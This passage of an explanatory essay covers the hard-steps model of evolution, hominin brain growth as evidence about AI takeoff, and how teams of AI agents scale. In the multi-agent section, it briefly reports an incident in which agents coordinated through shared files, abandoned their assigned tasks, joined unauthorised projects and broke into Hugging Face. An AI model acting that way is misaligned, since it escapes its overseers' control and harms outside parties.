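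He attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is essential but unlikely to happen in the time available. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), co-written by Hanson, notes that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953 for tumours that need several unlikely mutations. They can check its predictions against many patients, while Carter could check them against only one planet.

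Suppose that planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and that intelligence requires two hard steps, one after the other. The chance of completing both is then roughly half the square of the ratio of the habitable time to the average wait for a step.

| Average wait for each step | 100 billion years | 10,000 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that complete both steps | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 million |
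| Average date of the first step on those planets | 1.7 billion years | 1.7 billion years |
| Average date of the second step | 3.3 billion years | 3.3 billion years |

Intelligence is 10,000 times rarer in the right-hand column, yet the fossils on planets where it does evolve have the same dates. A planet has only 5 billion years to complete the steps, so the dates on planets that succeed depend mostly on that deadline and hardly at all on how long the steps usually take. This is an *observer selection effect*, because people can only find themselves where everything necessary for people has already happened.

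The dates do contain information about the number of steps. On successful planets, n hard steps divide the habitable time into n + 1 parts that are equal on average. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun shines steadily, which implied only one or two steps. In later models, the brightening Sun leaves only about another billion years for complex life. On that estimate, people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable time, which fits four steps best. Watson reduces this to two or three by allowing for about 1.5 billion years in which the planet was still changing and the next step could not yet occur.

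### An estimate that depends on its starting assumptions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They assumed that life, complex cells, sex and intelligence arose in four transitions, each with a constant chance of happening once the previous one had occurred. They allowed the average wait for each to be anything from a few minutes to 10 billion billion years, and treated every tenfold range in between as equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates, taking into account that nobody would exist to observe a failure.

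Before the dates of evolutionary transitions are taken into account, the assumptions imply an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence. Including one plausible set of dates lowers this probability to 0.03 per cent. It also gives an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24, and the observable universe has only about 10^24 stars.

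The second figure depends much less on fossils than it seems to. If the chances were constant, the dates are strong evidence against typical waits far shorter than the actual ones. But as the table above shows, waits of a thousand billion years and of a billion billion years predict almost the same dates, so the choice between them depends on the initial assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that if each average wait were capped at about 16 billion years, there would be a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has a better than 1 in 10 chance of arising. They consider such a cap unreasonable because some steps may have needed an extremely rare combination of events. Nobody knows enough about the origin of life or of complex cells to say whether those steps did.

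### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues think luck may not be necessary to explain the delays. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only around 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells could live with far less, but probably not with the traces present before about 2.4 billion years ago. On this account, each step came fairly soon after the planet became fit for it, and people evolved late because the conditions they needed took so long to develop.

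Supporters of hard steps reply that some steps happened only once in billions of years, which suggests that they were unlikely. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first organisms to make an innovation may fill all the available space. They may also destroy the conditions that made the innovation possible. Oxygen-producing bacteria, for example, destroyed the conditions for the chemistry that probably started life. Or the innovation may have happened several times, with the other lines dying out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own light-harvesting bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done the same. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would have counted them as a second case.

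Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and oxygen can't explain everything in the table. Watson argues that photosynthesis, which produced the oxygen, may itself have been a hard step. He also sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which two late transitions had to wait for oxygen. The estimated odds of intelligence improved, but there was still a probability of more than 60 per cent that they were below 1 in 10^12, again partly because of the starting assumptions.

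The atmospheres of distant planets could help settle whether the evolution of complex life required hard steps. If it did not, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich air, but Watson expects astronomers to find almost no such planets. Finding oxygen alone would not prove his model wrong, since some chemical reactions produce it without life.

### Whether engineers can take encouragement from evolution

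Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that human evolution shows that artificial intelligence is feasible. They reason that since a blind process produced intelligence, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument works only if intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who considered the argument would live on a planet where it had.

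How much this objection matters depends on a dispute about what people may infer from their own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. Easy intelligence would fill many more planets with observers, so the assumption makes the extreme case extremely unlikely and the argument survives. But it also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us should be certain that it is real. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will find such conclusions objectionable.

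Under the main alternative, the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who actually exist. All of those observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether it was easy or hard, so the fact that it evolved here isn't evidence either way. The argument then needs evidence that observer selection can't have produced.

The timing of hard steps provides a little evidence about how difficult it was for human intelligence to evolve. Hard steps should be scattered across the whole history of life. If three occurred at random times in the 4.5 billion years before humans emerged, the chance that any fell within the last 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is only about 0.4 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in that period, but even one could be enough to make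 human intelligence extremely rare.

### Crows, octopuses and separately built brains

Repeated evolution is better evidence, because observers must find that each step necessary for their existence happened once, but they could exist without it having happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Shulman and Bostrom also describe Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

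*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots match chimpanzees on complex mental tasks, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 324 million years ago. Biologists have long debated whether the two groups inherited the brain circuits behind such abilities from that ancestor or evolved them separately.

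*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) traces how sensory circuits form in the forebrains of chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar work, but their neurons arise at different times and in different regions of the embryo. Neurons that dampen activity develop in much the same way in all three animals, while most of those that excite it have diverged. Co-author Marco Grillo compares the result to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Quanta Magazine draws a wider conclusion in its headline, *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). But the study looked at sensory circuits, so it is indirect evidence about planning or tool use.

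These cases count against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal takes extraordinary luck, but they don't show how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence. Shulman sets out the remaining possibilities in slides published by MIRI. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from clever animals, or that last transition may be a hard step. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses, crows and people may also have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case all three benefited from the same luck. The absence of a second technological species doesn't settle whether the last step is hard, since the first such species may take over the niche and prevent others from evolving.

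### Opening a lock with and without clicks

Hanson illustrates hard steps with people who open combination locks by trial and error, without remembering what they have tried. A lock with five dials of ten digits takes them 100,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, they could open it in at most 50. The long wait comes from guessing blindly, so it is little guide to how long the lock would take with better feedback.

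Natural selection favours changes that help immediately, and a hard step is a stretch of evolution with few such changes or none. Selection also rewards survival in general, and rewards intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the extra energy and slower growth it requires. Much of selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems, or on mutations that recur and kill their carriers every time. Engineers can reward partial progress towards intelligence directly, keep parts that aren't useful yet, and study brains that already work.

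Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing it would take to rerun evolution without using these advantages. Simulating every animal's neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might reduce the requirement by a factor of 10^5 or of 10^25, and they found no good basis for choosing between such figures. The answer depends on how many parts of intelligence a designer could recognise as working before the whole system works, which can't be determined from fossil dates.

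## The hominin brain: rapid growth and what it shows

Shulman and Bostrom left open how hard the last stretch of evolution was, from clever ape to human. Researchers can measure brain growth over much of this period from surviving skulls, and brain volume roughly tripled in about three million years. Yudkowsky puts this record first among his reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion, because he sees no sign in it that minds became harder to improve as they got better.

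### Three million years of skulls

Hominins are humans and all extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists brain volumes by species, measured as the space inside the skull. Chimpanzees average 405 ml.

| | Years ago | Average, ml | Range, ml | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
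| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster*, Kenya | about 1.6 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 45,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |

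These species don't form a single line of descent, and several of the averages rest on only four to six skulls. Two late species also kept very small brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of around 510 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia about 100,000 years ago, had a brain of 426 ml. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *H. floresiensis* could still make sophisticated tools.

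Hominin brains grew in two bursts. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stopped growing until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Brains were therefore growing for only about 1.2 of the 3.2 million years.

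Gingerich also estimated that average brain size changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. The net change over the whole period was more than a thousand times slower, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. If every generation had changed in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations, though a real population would run out of suitable genetic variation long before that. Still, the gap between the short-term and net rates is so wide that a lack of conditions in which larger brains were an advantage probably slowed growth much more than a lack of mutations that enlarge brains.

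Those conditions had to be good, because brains need a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest.

### Growth within species or with new ones

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped when new species appeared. They used 285 skulls and ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, varying the uncertain dates, body weights and species labels. Later skulls within a species were larger. After allowing for body size and how the species were related, they found no separate trend from earlier species to later ones. New species apparently started with brains the size their ancestors' had reached.

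The growth also got faster. Early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* show a shallow trend, while Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* show steep ones. Püschel and colleagues say this fits a positive feedback between brain size and something like culture or language. Larger brains would allow better tools and more shared knowledge, which would make a still larger brain more useful. This process would be self-amplifying, but a trend in skull sizes can't confirm that it happened. Miller, Barton and Nunn also found that accelerating growth fitted the hominin data better than steady growth (*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, 2019).

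A year earlier, Tattersall and colleagues had argued instead that most increases in brain size came with the arrival of new species. The East African skulls often assigned to *H. ergaster* show no increase over about 800,000 years. The clearest trend within a species is in the *H. erectus* skulls from Java, but it weakens if the youngest of them belong to a different species.

The disagreement is partly about labels, because splitting a growing lineage into two species makes gradual growth look like a jump. Püschel and colleagues got much the same result under several alternative classifications, which favours their view. But they had no individual body weight for 184 of their 285 skulls, so they drew one at random for each from the range for similar specimens.

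The acceleration looks stronger in absolute terms than in proportional terms. Going by the averages in the table and the middle of each date range, brains grew by about 205 ml per million years between *A. afarensis* and *H. ergaster*, 335 ml between *H. ergaster* and *H. heidelbergensis*, and 735 ml between *H. heidelbergensis* and late Ice Age *H. sapiens*. In proportional terms, the rates are 39, 39 and 72 per cent per million years, so growth sped up only in the last period.

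### Whether brains have shrunk since the Ice Age

Tattersall and colleagues report an average volume of 1,330 ml for more than 500 modern skulls, 11 per cent below their average for the late Ice Age. They attribute the fall to language and symbolic thought, which they think produced better results with less brain tissue.

Researchers disagree about whether and when human brains shrank. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that it happened because people had begun to rely on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from about the last hundred years, which made the sample too uneven to date a change 3,000 years ago. DeSilva's team replied that brains have shrunk, even if the date is uncertain. Christopher Ruff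 and colleagues had reported in 1997 that bodies shrank over the same period, so brains may not have become smaller relative to body size.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that a body can use its energy in many ways. If moving a little energy from the brain to the immune system would produce more surviving offspring, selection will favour the move. In a species near equilibrium, the last bit of energy should therefore produce the same gain in fitness wherever it goes.

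A mutation might improve the brain's organisation so that it does the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is of little use, or extra neurons add little thinking, selection should then favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better organisation raised the return on brain tissue. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting because each unit of money buys more light.

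How much this rules out is easier to see with a small model. Let x be the size of the brain, e its efficiency, and c the fitness cost of each unit of tissue. Let the benefit of thinking be a(ex)^p, where a is how much thinking matters and p is between 0 and 1. A lower p means that returns diminish faster. Benefit minus cost is then greatest at

x = (a p e^p / c)^(1/(1−p))

A more efficient brain should therefore be larger. If the benefit grows only with the logarithm of ex, however, the best size is a/c, regardless of efficiency. If returns diminish faster still, a more efficient brain should be smaller. So if better organisation caused the growth, returns were better than logarithmic. That counts against the most sceptical position on AI, that an investment of w returns only log(w).

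But returns could have diminished steeply. Quadrupling the brain requires a fourfold gain in efficiency if p is a half, and a 64-fold gain if p is a quarter. With p at a quarter, doubling the brain adds only 19 per cent to the benefit. Yudkowsky himself says that we can learn very little from the record about the size of the returns.

The equation also shows the weak point of the argument. Brains would grow without any improvement in their organisation if tissue became less burdensome (a lower c) or if thinking came to matter more (a higher a). Even with logarithmic returns, cutting c to a quarter would quadruple brain size.

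### Cheaper energy, harder problems and clever rivals

Hominins seem to have evolved to use more energy. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that people use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees, after allowing for body size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's roughly 28 billion, so by her estimate the human brain needs about 350 more kilocalories a day, all of which the larger energy budget could cover.

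Much of the extra energy presumably came from a better diet. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that our ancestors would have had to feed for more than nine hours a day to support a human brain and body on raw ape food, and argued that cooking removed this limit. But good evidence for regular use of fire comes mostly from the last 400,000 years, long after brains began to grow. Meat and stone tools came earlier, though Tattersall and colleagues point out that some australopiths made stone tools before 2.8 million years ago and their brains didn't grow afterwards.

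Readily available energy therefore doesn't fully explain the growth of hominin brains. A species with energy to spare can also grow larger bodies or have more young, and hominins put a good deal of it into brains. That suggests the returns on brain tissue were fairly good, though it doesn't show that they rose. There may also have been a feedback loop in which cleverer hominins got better food, which supported larger brains.

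Competition is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If hominins mainly needed to outwit one another, being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring many more offspring while adding little ability to solve other problems. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, where everyone prefers whichever mate seems cleverest. An AI system working on protein folding gets no comparable benefit from being slightly better than another system. Great problem-solving ability can also fail to bring many offspring, as in Yudkowsky's example of von Neumann, who had only one child.

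Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tested such explanations in 2018 with a model of how a growing body divides its energy between the brain and other tissues. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30 per cent required cooperation, and 10 per cent were contests between groups. Contests between individuals seemed unimportant. If the model is right, brains grew mostly to solve practical problems, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But the percentages depend on assumptions about how skill translates into food, a relationship nobody can measure for an extinct species.

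González-Forero's later model, from 2024, undermines the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that selection favored larger brains when their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection acts instead on the number of mature egg follicles, and the brain grows because the same genetic changes affect both. But the link between follicles and brains appears only if life is difficult and further learning keeps bringing benefits, probably because culture supplies more to learn. The model therefore still needs returns to learning that diminish slowly, and much of the brain growth in it depends on culture.

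If brains really have shrunk since the Ice Age because thinking became more efficient, then by Yudkowsky's test the returns on brain tissue had fallen by then. He allows that this may have happened in recent history. The returns would then have levelled off at about the time human technology began to advance rapidly.

### Three times as many neurons

Yudkowsky credits better brain organisation with most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain were enough, people would have evolved much sooner.

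Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest a larger role for size. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg to have the 86 billion neurons a human has. She also stresses where the neurons are. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in planning and reasoning. Humans have about 16 billion there.

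On this account, people are clever because they have the most cortical neurons, and the returns on brain size are better than Yudkowsky thinks. However, a 2014 study that used a different counting method estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons. Brain size relative to body size is no better a guide to intelligence. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that ranking capuchin monkeys and gorillas by this measure reverses their order in cognitive ability.

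Yudkowsky accepts that a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. He thinks the few hundred thousand generations since the two lineages split were too few for much complex new machinery to evolve. So either modest changes in wiring had large effects, or most of the gain in intelligence came from the extra neurons. Brain size and organisation changed together, and each may have increased the returns from the other, so fossils can't show how much each contributed.

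### From slow selection to a self-improving mind

Yudkowsky also points out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that selection, an outside pressure that stayed roughly constant, kept producing improvements. If a mind improved itself instead, each gain would speed up the next. Such a mind would either stall early, because it was too weak to make useful changes, or get past that point and accelerate.

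In Jones's equation with constant effort, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If we treat the two stretches of evolution as successive doublings of ability, a tenfold slowdown would mean a β of about 3.3. The absence of such a slowdown shows only that β was below 3.3. A self-improving mind accelerates only if β is below λ, which is probably no more than 1, so the claim about tenfold delays is too weak to support the conclusion.

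Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that a chart of brain size against time looks straight or curves upwards. In Jones's equation, a straight line implies a β of 1 and an upward curve implies a β below 1. That would be good evidence for acceleration if brain volume measured the ability to improve minds and selection had been constant, but neither is likely. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably strengthened as hominins competed more by thinking, which could make steady or even falling returns look like rising ones. The long periods without growth that Gingerich found also weaken this evidence, because elapsed time is a poor measure of effort if selection favoured larger brains less than half the time.

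He argues in defence that helpful mutations can't have become very weak. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Much weaker ones nearly always disappear, so if the returns had collapsed, evolution would have stopped. This sets a minimum for how much each improvement raised fitness, but not for how much it raised intelligence, because stronger competition can make a small mental advantage lead to many more offspring.

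### Children, apes and accumulated culture

The most impressive return on the hominin brain is what people have done with it. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky observes that human brains work well even on the Moon, though nothing had prepared them for it. Chimpanzees have achieved nothing comparable. But people are also far more numerous and can talk, so the gap in achievement doesn't measure the difference between a single human brain and a single chimpanzee's.

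In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68 per cent of the time and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes about 35 per cent.

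Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to all of their culture's knowledge. The comparison may have favored the children, since the experimenters were human and most of the children could already talk. It also left out human adults, whose brains have had many more years to develop. Still, if human brains were simply better at everything, the children should have done better on the physical tasks as well.

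In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on earlier successes, using a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage after 30 hours. Many three- and four-year-old children reached it within two and a half hours, and those who received more help and instruction from other children got further.

Henrich, whose model of skill loss in Tasmania was described earlier, argues that such learning explains most of our success. He points to explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living on nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha people did. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

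This matters for AI because a species can perhaps start to accumulate knowledge only once. If most of the human advantage came from crossing that threshold, it is no guide to what a further improvement in brains would bring. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly over the threshold, since they can't copy skills directly between brains as AI systems could between themselves. But he acknowledges that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to almost perfect accumulation. On the other hand, printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, although it came much later. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. That is a reasonable judgement about what is likely, but the skull evidence can't confirm it.

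### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes that the human take-off is a guide to how suddenly AI will improve. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a transformative AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already change the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample because they are close relatives of humans with similar brains, yet they have had almost no effect on the world.

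Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness rather than technology, and that progress in fitness may have been quite smooth. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly when it happens to come along with something else. Evolution also can't plan ahead, and an individual who passes on knowledge gets little of the benefit. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the easy gains in usefulness along the way. "Slow" is relative here, since Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it first doubles within one.

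In a conversation published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers that evolution works by adding genes, and that not very many separate us from chimpanzees. Yet the additions that helped our ancestors chip stone and outwit each other also let people design nuclear reactors. He concludes that some small changes to a mind must make a great many abilities possible at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thinks Christiano simply assumes that AI will develop more smoothly.

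This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks such changes don't exist, but a weaker one to the claim that developers would find partial versions first. Chimpanzees are the wrong species to treat as a partial version of a human, because we had closer relatives that are now extinct. According to Tattersall and colleagues, *Homo heidelbergensis* had spears and built shelters, so an intermediate did exist, though it had far less than a tenth of our present impact.

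Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), suggests why culture might arrive suddenly even under direct selection. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people before it is lost, but at 95 per cent it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore double how long knowledge lasts, and the next small improvement has an even larger effect. A commenter on the post objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep may still rise gradually. Ngo also doubts that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change, giving this only a 30 per cent chance. If they overlook one for years, its effects could be sudden when they find it.

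In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope instead attributes the human take-off to culture. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, because its genes passed on very little of that learning. Once culture preserved what people learned, progress sped up sharply. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because what a system learns stays in its parameters, which developers can copy. A system that learned a great deal while in use and lost it all after each task would be closer to the human case.

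Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that these monkeys would advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did. But Ngo leans slightly towards expecting another sudden take-off, because a little culture may be of little use until an animal is nearly human in other ways.

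## Teams of AI agents: whether artificial collectives scale better than human ones

If people owe much of their success to learning from one another, AI systems might gain even more by working in groups. Yudkowsky thinks human groups are a low standard for comparison. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 win over an internet team as evidence that people combine their intelligence inefficiently, presumably because speech is too slow to join many brains into one. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps, can exchange text far faster than people can talk.

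### Kasparov's opponents and other human groups

The internet team had a day for each move, and four young masters recommended moves before its members voted. Everyone looked at the same board and had to agree on one move, so there was little work to divide.

One game is also weak evidence. If Kasparov had an 80 per cent chance of winning when groups combine their members' skills badly and a 40 per cent chance when they combine them well, his win would only double the odds that groups combine them badly. The same people might also have played better under a different voting rule.

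Controlled studies do find that people produce less per person in groups. In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that eight men pulling on a rope pulled only about four times as hard as one. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people produced fewer ideas when brainstorming aloud in groups than when the same number worked alone. The main cause was that only one person could speak at a time.

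In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally better than others by giving varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. One statistical factor explained over 40 per cent of the differences in performance between groups. This "collective intelligence" was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions.

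Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed such data in 2017 and argued that the tasks were too weakly related to support a general factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. A 2021 meta-analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others again found the factor. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Both sides sought to explain why some small groups do better than others, and neither measured the effect of doubling a group's size.

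### What changes when the members are programs

A company can start another copy of a trained AI agent as soon as it has a free computer. Agents can also work from the same files, so each can use the others' results.

Shared files can organise agents without anyone planning it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. The notes preserved useful findings, but they also led later agents to abandon their assigned tasks and join unauthorised projects, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

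Communication has improved less than copying. Today's agents mostly send one another text, so each has to compress what it knows into a message that the others must then read. If everyone reads everyone else, the cost grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a debate:

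KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the total tokens in a question and its answer. If r is a half, two rounds of debate use as many tokens as 20 independent answers with five agents, and as many as 495 independent answers with thirty agents.

### Forty copies of one model

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 41 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

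Statisticians have a formula for cases in between. If ρ is the correlation between members' answers, N members are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.7, five copies are worth 1.3 independent members and forty are worth 1.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports almost exactly this for copies of one model. Accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, no better than one agent alone. The paper mainly blames preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. If that is right, developers could reduce the problem by training models differently.

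Discussion can make copies even more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions and then revise their answers. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that reconsidered their own answers produced as much variety as about six independent members, while 30 that read one another's answers produced only as much as 1.8 independent members would. Much of the extra variety in the first group consisted of different wrong answers, so it was less useful than it sounds.

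The experiment also included a placebo, in which agents saw answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic problems, the placebo worked about as well as letting agents reconsider their own answers, and real debate did no better. Most of the benefit usually credited to debate therefore seems to come from giving agents a second try.

Mixing models can make a team's errors less correlated. In the prediction-market study, combining two model families raised the effective number of members from 1.4 to about 2.3. But the added model may be weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that mixed teams under a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without a leader gained about two points.

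### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect much more from artificial groups. They think the idea of a single mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, including language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than better brains. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they supported, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.

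Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could form its own team. They therefore want as much effort to go into institutions for agents, with defined roles and checks on power, as into the agents themselves.

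Part of their evidence comes from single models. In earlier work with others, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing at length before they answer, often produce something like a debate between different points of view. Strengthening this pattern improved accuracy. But the debate happens within one system, with no messages to send and no separate memories to reconcile. The finding is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that the disagreement has to be between separate agents.

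The historical evidence is also open to dispute. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat, but Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. The comparison with cities has a similar weakness, since larger American cities had more inventors per person, but those inventors were no more productive.

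Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters much whether a system is one mind or many. If a hundred agents behave from the outside like one system pursuing a goal, he expects the same consequences as from a single agent. The difference clearly affects who could control such a system, but it matters less for growth, because Jones's equation depends on how much research gets done, whatever kind of mind does it. Evans and colleagues don't estimate how fast a society of agents would improve.

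### Better teamwork or more computation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports the most striking gain. A lead agent divided a question among other agents, which searched the web at the same time and reported back. The team scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by splitting up the list, whereas the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

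Teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for single agents, so the team probably did far more computation. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On a related test of web searching, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The model's ability also mattered, since switching to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

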